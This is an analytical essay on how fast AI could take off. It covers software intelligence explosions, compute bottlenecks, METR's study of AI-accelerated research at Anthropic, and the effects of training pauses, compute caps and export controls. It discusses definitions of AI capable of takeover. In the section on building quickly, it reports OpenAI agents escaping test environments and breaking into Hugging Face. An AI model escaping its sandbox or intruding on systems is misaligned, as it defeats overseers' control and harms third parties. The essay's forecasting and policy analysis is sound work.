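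One card also wouldn't be enough to train the system quickly unless the system learned faster than people do, since a human takes about twenty years to grow up. A laboratory could use thousands of chips instead, but only if the new method let them learn in parallel and combine the results.

### Why the arrival might be gradual

Critics of sudden takeoff expect the first version of any new method to work badly. Researchers try it on a small model, fix what goes wrong, and scale it up over several rounds. An early version should also be able to run on the same chips, so a somewhat weaker AI would come before a far more capable one. This argument fails if a method does nothing useful until it is complete, but few AI methods have been like that.

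Another objection is that the first system of a new kind will probably need a large cluster, because developers learn to do the same job with less computation only later. According to one reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, AI running on a much bigger cluster would be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. By then, the world would look very different from the unprepared one that Byrnes describes.

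Another reply puts the chance at about 3% that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. It gives about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress, or perhaps 400 times as much effective computation, before AI can fully automate AI research. These are one person's guesses, but it makes sense that the second is higher, because a sudden jump at a company with a million chips depends on far fewer assumptions than Byrnes's scenario does.

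*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* also calls a sudden jump improbable, and argues that people who predict one have neglected the physical and engineering limits of computing. Those limits are a good reason to doubt that software can keep improving endlessly, but a weaker reason to doubt a hundredfold gain, since nobody has shown that today's language models are anywhere near them.

The history of AI mostly suggests that a new algorithm would make existing chips more capable gradually. The transformer is the largest measured algorithmic advance, but its early lead was modest. In 2017 the base model beat ConvS2S, a convolutional rival, by only about two BLEU points on German translation, with a third of the chip time. Its advantage grew over the following years as companies built larger clusters.

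Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed a similar course. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023 and released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. Outsiders saw a sharp improvement, but OpenAI's staff had been working toward it for most of a year. Greenblatt and Mallen cite these models as an example of a large algorithmic advance, so a big improvement can come from software and still take many months.

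The large stock of chips weakens the comparison with 2017, however. Suppose a new method's gain grows with compute C as C^0.28, as it did for transformers over LSTMs. If the gain were a factor of 2 in a test with 10²⁰ FLOP, it would be about 96 in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of early transformers had to wait years for computers capable of such a run. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 could have completed one in little more than three days. A careful laboratory would test several sizes first and see the trend, so the result might surprise its competitors more than its own researchers.

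A sudden jump could also start from existing language models. They already know far more than any person and work much faster, but they don't keep learning from experience as people do. If someone added this missing ability, the system might overtake human experts almost as soon as it worked. The usual reply is again that the first version would probably be poor. One critic of this idea gives about a 10% chance that a breakthrough will lead to very powerful AI within a month from a much lower starting point, and about a 40% chance that very powerful AI will come during a burst of faster progress set off by a new method less than a year old. A forecast of rapid change over months seems much easier to defend than one of change over days.

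### Other routes to fast progress

A fast takeoff does not depend on one brilliant algorithm. Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a developer could build AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its existing trend. Expanding production that much would take years and involve many companies and governments, so it would give the world a warning. Besides AI that improves itself in an accelerating loop, they list several ways to avoid it:

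- ordinary progress in software and chips happens to bring very rapid gains around that level of ability
- a developer with high revenue or an impressive demonstration buys many more existing chips
- a large algorithmic advance opens up a new set of easy improvements
- AI speeds up software research once, without setting off a continuing loop
- secrecy or regulation holds back the competitors, so even slower progress is enough

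They estimate about a 75% chance that this is feasible and about a 60% chance that it happens, assuming AI surpasses the best human experts at everything before 2040. Both figures cover all the routes together, so the chance of a single large algorithmic advance must be lower. A company could also combine routes, for instance by using a new method to attract investment and then renting more chips.

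Greenblatt and Mallen count an AI as capable of takeover if it would have more than a 25% chance of success, with human allies if necessary, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. One commenter argues that today's systems might already meet this definition, because a company or country with a monopoly on AI would have such a large advantage. Greenblatt and Mallen concede that their definition is awkward. A later version in the discussion depends instead on whether governments and other institutions could still stop the takeover within a few months.

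Another commenter doubts that software can advance rapidly on its own. AI has improved while chips, spending and algorithms all advanced together, and software has always moved faster than chip production. The commenter sees no reason for that balance to change just as AI becomes dangerous. The reply is that the research workforce could grow abruptly at that point. Human researchers are slow to train and expensive to hire, but once AI systems can do their work, a company can add thousands of researchers by running more copies on chips it already has.

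## Could AI-run research deliver such gains with no new chips?

If AI systems could do all of a laboratory's research, each improvement in their software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then improve the software again. If this loop keeps speeding up progress while the stock of chips stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good described a more general version in 1965, in which machines design ever better machines. The loop could stop if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, or if there are too few chips to test those ideas.

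### The condition for acceleration

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought says that progress accelerates if r is above 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency. Each new doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, but twice as many researchers share the work. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

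2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows two runs in which the first doubling takes four months.

| Doubling | r = 0.7, months taken | r = 0.7, total months | r = 1.4, months taken | r = 1.4, total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 2nd | 5.4 | 9 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 3rd | 7.2 | 17 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 5th | 13 | 40 | 1.8 | 14 |
| 10th | 58 | 214 | 0.7 | 19 |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. That takes eighteen years if r is 0.7 and nineteen months if r is 1.4. If r is 0.7, automating research would still speed up progress at first, but the speed-up would fade.

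The formula cannot hold for long when r is above 1. When r is 1.4, it gives infinitely many doublings in the three months after the tenth doubling. Training a new model takes about three months, so by the third doubling, doublings would come faster than developers can train new models. But developers could combine several improvements in one training run, and fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker.

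Forethought cites an estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) that r is about 1.2 for cognitive work, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In the example above, an r of 1.2 gives ten doublings in about two years. The top of the range gives them in ten months and the bottom in about 6,000 years, so the estimate hardly narrows down how fast an explosion would be. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Adding AI-designed chips raises this to 75%, and adding robots that build chip factories raises it to 90%, but those loops are slower because they require manufacturing new chips.

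### Thirteen orders of magnitude

How far an explosion could go depends on how much better software can get. Forethought measures this in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Its summary says software could add about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, though its detailed working gives about 12:

- the first AI to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train
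- a person learns with about 10²⁴ FLOP, so matching human learning would save 5 orders of magnitude
- software could then improve on the brain by about 7 more

The figure for a person is close to thirty years of brain activity at Carlsmith's central estimate. Across his main range, the saving could be anywhere from 3 to 7 orders of magnitude, rather than 5. The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP is also uncertain, because Forethought assumed it for a system that did not yet exist. If 10²⁷ FLOP were enough, the saving would be two orders of magnitude smaller.

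The last step, a further seven orders of magnitude, is the weakest. The brain shows that learning with about 10²⁴ FLOP is possible, but there is no such example for 10¹⁷. One H100 does that many operations in under two minutes, so a single chip would have to take less than two minutes to train a model that matches a top human expert. Forethought is very uncertain about this step. Its estimate also counts only training efficiency and leaves out other software improvements, so the total could be too low as well as too high.

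A takeoff would need far less than a gain of 13 orders of magnitude. Forethought calculates that 13 orders of magnitude would produce about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the recent relationship between compute and ability continues. At that rate, the thousandfold gain in the table would produce roughly one.

### When experiments run short

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that a million AI researchers with no spare chips could not test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into a formula that economists use for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

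F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is cognitive labour by people and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

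When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. F therefore cannot rise above γ^(1/ρ)K, however many researchers the laboratory adds, and K is fixed because there are no new chips. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γL^(1−γ), which grows without limit as L grows. The table shows the effect of adding labour alone if γ is 0.5 and F starts at 1.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
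|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 35 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 10.9 | 100 | 3,240 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 16 | none | none |

A ceiling on research effort would eventually end the acceleration, since ideas keep getting harder to find, unless each improvement made the next so much easier to find that progress accelerated without extra effort. But human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. A value of r measured in the past can mislead because, if σ is below 1, r for cognitive work falls towards zero as AI researchers multiply. Even so, the ceiling may be far away. With σ at 0.8, research could speed up tenfold before the shortage of chips stopped further acceleration.

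Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's ratio of compute to staff with the relative prices of the two. Their basic model gave 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. Their other model, which replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, gave −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

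The models give different results because compute got much cheaper while experiments got more expensive. As the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which we would expect if compute could replace staff. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. That the companies spent a growing share on experiments even as their relative price rose suggests that staff cannot replace them.

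Neither estimate is solid. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Limiting the data to 2020 onwards lowered the first estimate to 1.49, and calculating compute prices another way lowered it to 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89, unlike the original estimate, implies a ceiling.

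Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that compute and the length of tasks AI can complete both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. This is consistent with progress depending on compute, but also with software improving steadily for other reasons. Their forecasting model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so its results are not evidence against one.

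Research may also need people for some time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that human labour becomes the bottleneck if AI can do only some parts of the work. By Amdahl's law, the steps that people still do at their old speed limit how much faster research can go. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates progress that makes AI cheaper to run from progress that lets it do more tasks, since only the second reduces the share of work left to people. Its model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

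### Methods that only work in large runs

Whitfill and Wu's two models differ in whether small experiments are enough. If researchers can test an idea with a thousandth of the compute and predict how it will do at full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Such predictions are harder for scale-dependent improvements, whose gain changes with the size of the training run.

Henry Josephson, who worked with Sanderson and Foley on the GPT-2 tests, thinks the results make a software intelligence explosion less likely. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from better algorithms to advances that need a lot of compute, chiefly the transformer and its derivatives. Multi-query attention, for instance, did not look very useful in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on models too small to run short of memory. Labs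 with fixed hardware would keep finding smaller improvements but might miss the large ones.

DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million hours on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson notes that the methods behind most of this saving work best at scale. The comparison shows how much computing good algorithms can save a company with limited chips, but it is weaker evidence about whether such a company could have discovered those algorithms with small models alone.

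According to Josephson, Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the number of truly full-size runs worldwide has fallen. Josephson answers that "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent gains. This also supports Davidson's side, because OpenAI had the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s for research at the end of 2025, enough to run about 2,900 experiments of 300 chips each at once. If experiments of that size are informative, a large laboratory could make a lot of progress before it needed more chips.

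Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale dependence could point either way. The case for slower progress starts from the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. On their projections, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the growing scale of the largest runs, but only 155 times as efficient at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the gain came from a single change, the switch to transformers. These figures may understate scale dependence, because other studies found that mixture-of-experts models gave a gain of 7 to 20 times that grew with scale, instead of a constant 2.

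The case for faster progress is that larger training runs expose methods nobody could have detected before. In 2026 even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the main method behind reasoning models, is probably another example. It rewards a model for correct solutions, so it teaches very little to a model too weak to find any. Forethought suggests that runs of 10³² FLOP might reveal many methods that are useless at 10²⁷. If so, the past rate of discovery would be a poor guide to the future rate.

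The evidence for slower progress is better because it is based on measured gains, though heavily extrapolated ones. The case for faster progress relies mostly on analogies, such as how much more humans can do than other primates with a brain that is largely a scaled-up version of theirs. Progress could also be fast at first and then slow. If chip growth stopped now, laboratories would be able to do larger runs than ever before and would have tested few of the ideas suited to runs of that size. AI researchers might work through those ideas quickly and then find that the next set needed more chips. Forethought describes a similar "bumpy" scenario, in which software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows until better or more plentiful chips arrive.

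### METR's study of Anthropic

The best direct evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from a single company. Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

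| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Unreleased models also affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could show one sudden jump instead of a faster trend, and that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

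A doubling in speed does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar acceleration, of 90%, in April 2024, around when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But METR's comparison period begins at about that point, so the new speed-up is in addition to the earlier one.

If AI did cause most of the speed-up, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If each used to contribute half of the growth, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double total growth. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. With σ at 1 and equal weights, tripling the pace of software progress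 through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates about tenfold, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

*When AI builds itself* also reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But code is only one part of research, and in a July note, METR (2026) shows that the eightfold increase could reflect either an enormous speed-up in coding that researchers put to limited use or a smaller speed-up in more valuable work. Anthropic writes that AI cannot yet design and build its successor without people, and METR found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

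More chips may explain a good deal of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase their compute in proportion. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew equally, labour would account for 55% of the increase, which cuts METR's 80% to 44%. Tripling software progress in this model takes three times as much labour if research compute also triples, but 7.4 times as much if compute stays fixed.

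This assumes that Anthropic could get the extra compute. It rented chips from xAI in 2026, but supply was tight. AI's share is therefore probably between 44% and 80%, if METR's guess is about right.

METR's finding shows that the loop between better AI and faster research has probably started to work, but not that it would keep accelerating without new chips, because Anthropic's chip supply was growing throughout. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that forecast is also for a company that can keep adding chips. A single doubling in speed is also weak evidence about r, which depends on how the pace changes over several doublings.

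Cotra's reasoning gives a rough idea of what would happen if training compute stopped growing. Software used to account for half of progress and would now be contributing three times as much, or 1.5 times the old total. Anthropic's models would at first keep improving at that rate, which is a quarter slower than now but still faster than before October 2025. After that, the pace would depend on whether AI labour grew quickly enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find and the number of experiments staying fixed. All the leading laboratories have kept adding chips, so none has tested this.

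## Do pauses and compute limits build up an overhang or contain it?

Proposals to slow AI usually involve pausing the training of new models or limiting how much computation a training run may use. Critics object that chips and ideas would accumulate under such a rule, and that developers would use them all at once when it ended. How much accumulates depends mostly on what else the rule restricts, especially whether factories keep making AI chips.

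### The case for building quickly

One argument against pausing is that it is safer to build powerful AI early, while chips are scarce. If the most capable AI always needs most of the world's chips, a breakthrough cannot produce thousands of powerful systems overnight, because there are no spare chips to run them on. AI can then improve only about as fast as factories expand, and people have time to get used to each model before the next one. If laboratories hold back, the stock of chips keeps growing for other reasons, and whoever eventually builds a powerful system can run a huge number of copies straight away.

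Some people worried about AI's dangers made this argument over the past decade or so, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave it in 2023 as a reason for moving fast. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts this history and calls the reasoning "a pretty bad argument".

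The argument assumes that chips will pile up whatever AI laboratories do. That made most sense when gamers paid for most GPUs, but it no longer holds because AI companies' own demand now drives production. Racing ahead therefore adds to the stock it was supposed to use up. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Altman himself went on to build far more computing hardware, though his doing so doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Another of the argument's premises also fails, since OpenAI was using only about a ninth of the AI chips running at the end of 2025.

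Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that a jump could still happen even if all the chips were already in use. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find much more efficient algorithms, and the same chips could then run a thousand systems instead of one. They think algorithms could become far more efficient because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

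They also point out that the chips used for training are free again afterwards. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as generating text, so chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next three at the same utilisation. Even at a tenth of that utilisation, they could run about 57,000 copies of the model, each writing ten tokens a second continuously.

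Their other evidence is weaker. They compare AI with the step from chimpanzees to humans, which was gradual from one generation to the next but far too fast for other animals to adapt. But evolution was not directed at building intelligence, and much of the human advantage came later, from culture.

They also doubt that encountering ever smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach people how to make AI safe. Events in 2026 are partial evidence against this view, because people did learn something from models too weak to cause a catastrophe, though mostly that they should slow down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, among other targets. After these and similar incidents, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development.

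### A two-year pause, with and without new chips

If governments stopped the training of new models for two years, companies could still use their chips. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a stopgap, a pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. But they could switch those chips back to training on the day the pause ended.

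The size of the jump then depends on how much chips and algorithms have improved in the meantime. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that computing power grows about 2.8-fold a year, which is close to the recent growth in chip sales. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. The table shows how much more effective computing power a developer could put into a training run after the pause than before it.

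| | Algorithms stand still | Algorithms improve 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 1 | 9 |
| Chips grow 2.8× a year | 7.8 | 71 |

A jump of 71 times is large but not unprecedented. By Forethought's estimates, it is equivalent to a little over half the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Without a pause, developers would reach the same 71 after two years, passing 8.4 after the first. So the pause would not leave AI any further ahead. It would replace two years of gradual improvement with one step, and much of the delay would be lost within a few months of the pause ending. The true figure after a pause would probably be below 71, because researchers would have no new models to help them and companies would have less reason to buy chips.

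Supporters of a stricter pause say that also limiting chip production would avoid an overhang, and the table mostly supports this. With no new chips, the jump falls from 71 to 9. The remaining jump comes entirely from better algorithms and disappears only if algorithmic research stops too. The 9 is probably too high, since researchers who cannot do large runs would miss some of the methods that work only at scale.

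Factories could restart after a limit on chip production ended, and companies might have built more factories in the meantime. But even at 2026 growth rates, the industry needs about nine months to double the world's computing power. A rebound that depends on making new chips is therefore slower and easier to see than one that uses chips already in data centres.

### Caps on training runs

Another approach is to allow training but cap its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Forethought discusses, recommends a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. That limit is strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek's V3, which needed roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 14.8 trillion tokens.

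The draft also notes that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. A fixed cap therefore gets looser as algorithms improve. If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, it fits under the cap after

t = ln(10²⁶/10²⁴) / ln k = ln 100 / ln k years

With k at 3, this is 4.2 years. The requirement is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years and still 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four. The answer depends heavily on k:

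| Yearly fall in required computation | Time until the task fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 1.9× (halving every 13 months) | 7.2 years |
| 3× | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years |

The tenfold rate is Epoch AI's rough guess for recent progress, including gains from better data. Gundlach and colleagues project the 13-month halving time for algorithms at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The slower rate is worth taking seriously because some improvements depend on scale. From 2014 to 2023, the compute used in large training runs grew about 4.6-fold a year. That growth alone raised the transformer's gain over the LSTM by a factor of 4.6^0.28, or about 1.5, each year. If the threefold figure includes an effect of this size, new ideas account for only about a twofold gain a year, and the cap holds for nearly seven years instead of 4.2. A cap would also prevent the large runs that reveal scale-dependent methods.

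The draft treaty would also ban research into better algorithms, a step it calls "controversial and normally a bad idea". Forethought argues that if most progress depends on scale, a cap alone would work better than the draft assumes, and the ban would matter less.

This is less certain for improvements other than pretraining methods. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering training data helps small runs but does harm once there is enough computing power, so developers under a cap would keep that benefit. Reinforcement learning probably does depend on scale, but nobody has measured how much. A limit on training also doesn't stop a company from running an existing model for longer on each problem.

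The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed nearly the opposite in its plan *AI 2040*. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Forethought reports that the largest training runs would still grow under this plan, from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² in 2035, while algorithms would improve more slowly than they do now.

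Such a plan would not leave a large stock of unused chips, but scale-dependent improvements would make it hard to carry out. A million-fold increase in compute would raise the gain from a method like the transformer by another factor of 48. Methods that nobody can tell from noise today would become obvious, and regulators would have to keep thousands of people from noticing or sharing them, which is much harder than counting chips.

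### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This is a small pause, but Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

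The estimated effect is much smaller in the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how the model works. It first estimates when AI will take over all of a laboratory's coding, by extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It then estimates when AI will match the best human researchers in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. After that, AI improves itself without human help. Three relationships drive progress through all the stages:

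- effective compute = training compute × S
- research effort = research taste × number of experiments
- growth in S = S^(1−β) × research effort

S is software efficiency, and β sets how much harder research gets as software improves. Better software raises effective compute, which improves research taste and so speeds up further software progress. If taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, progress can accelerate without new chips. The forecasters run the model many times with different settings and report the median.

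Delaying one pretraining run changes little in these equations. Experiments continue, so S keeps rising, and software provides most of the progress in most of the simulations. The chip supply also keeps growing, so a run that starts in January can be bigger and use better methods than one that started in November. The main loss is six weeks of research help from a stronger model. If research went 5–7% more slowly without that help, the delay would set research back by two to three days.

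A rule that applies to every new model has more effect. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for waiting periods that apply throughout takeoff.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
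|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) runs the same model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The paper explains that research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Because the paper uses the same equations, its result is not an independent check.

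These figures look more precise than they are. The model's developers say that many of its settings are intuitive guesses. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR's study of Anthropic implies that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that the model's conclusions survive simplification fairly well but depend on how to measure algorithmic progress, which remains very uncertain. The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the training delay, but Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, as RogerDearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

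Still, a pause that leaves experiments, chips and staff alone should have little lasting effect. Restricting experiments does more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. But the limit would also create an overhang. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research before the limit. If the limit ended, the company could increase its research computing more than fourfold without buying more chips.

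### Export controls and Chinese models

Limits on chips might also push researchers to find better algorithms, which would make the limits less effective. American export controls, which have restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips since 2022, are a partial test of this. DeepSeek, for example, redesigned its mixture-of-experts model around the slow links between H800 chips.

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but leads in research by only a few months. National totals are the wrong comparison for judging whether Chinese laboratories get far more out of each chip, because no single company uses all of its country's computing power. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart.

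A company with equally good algorithms but 3.5 times less computing power would be only about seven months behind. With chips growing 2.8-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year, so the lag is ln 3.5 / ln 8.4 years. It would be shorter if algorithms are now improving faster than threefold a year. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and the gap in computing power could explain a lead of that size without any special Chinese advantage in algorithms.

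If the real lag were only four months, Chinese methods would have to get about 1.7 times as much from each chip. Scarcity could be one reason and copying another. Chinese companies can train on the outputs of American models, and Parrack warns that they could also steal weights or algorithmic secrets. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because there would be less to copy. Published research also narrows the gap. Nobody can observe how the same Chinese engineers would have done with plenty of chips.

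Export controls are therefore good evidence that scarcity changes which algorithms people develop, but weak evidence that it makes those algorithms much better overall. Even if scarcity accounted for the whole factor of 1.7, that one-off gain would make a task achievable under a training cap only about six months sooner.
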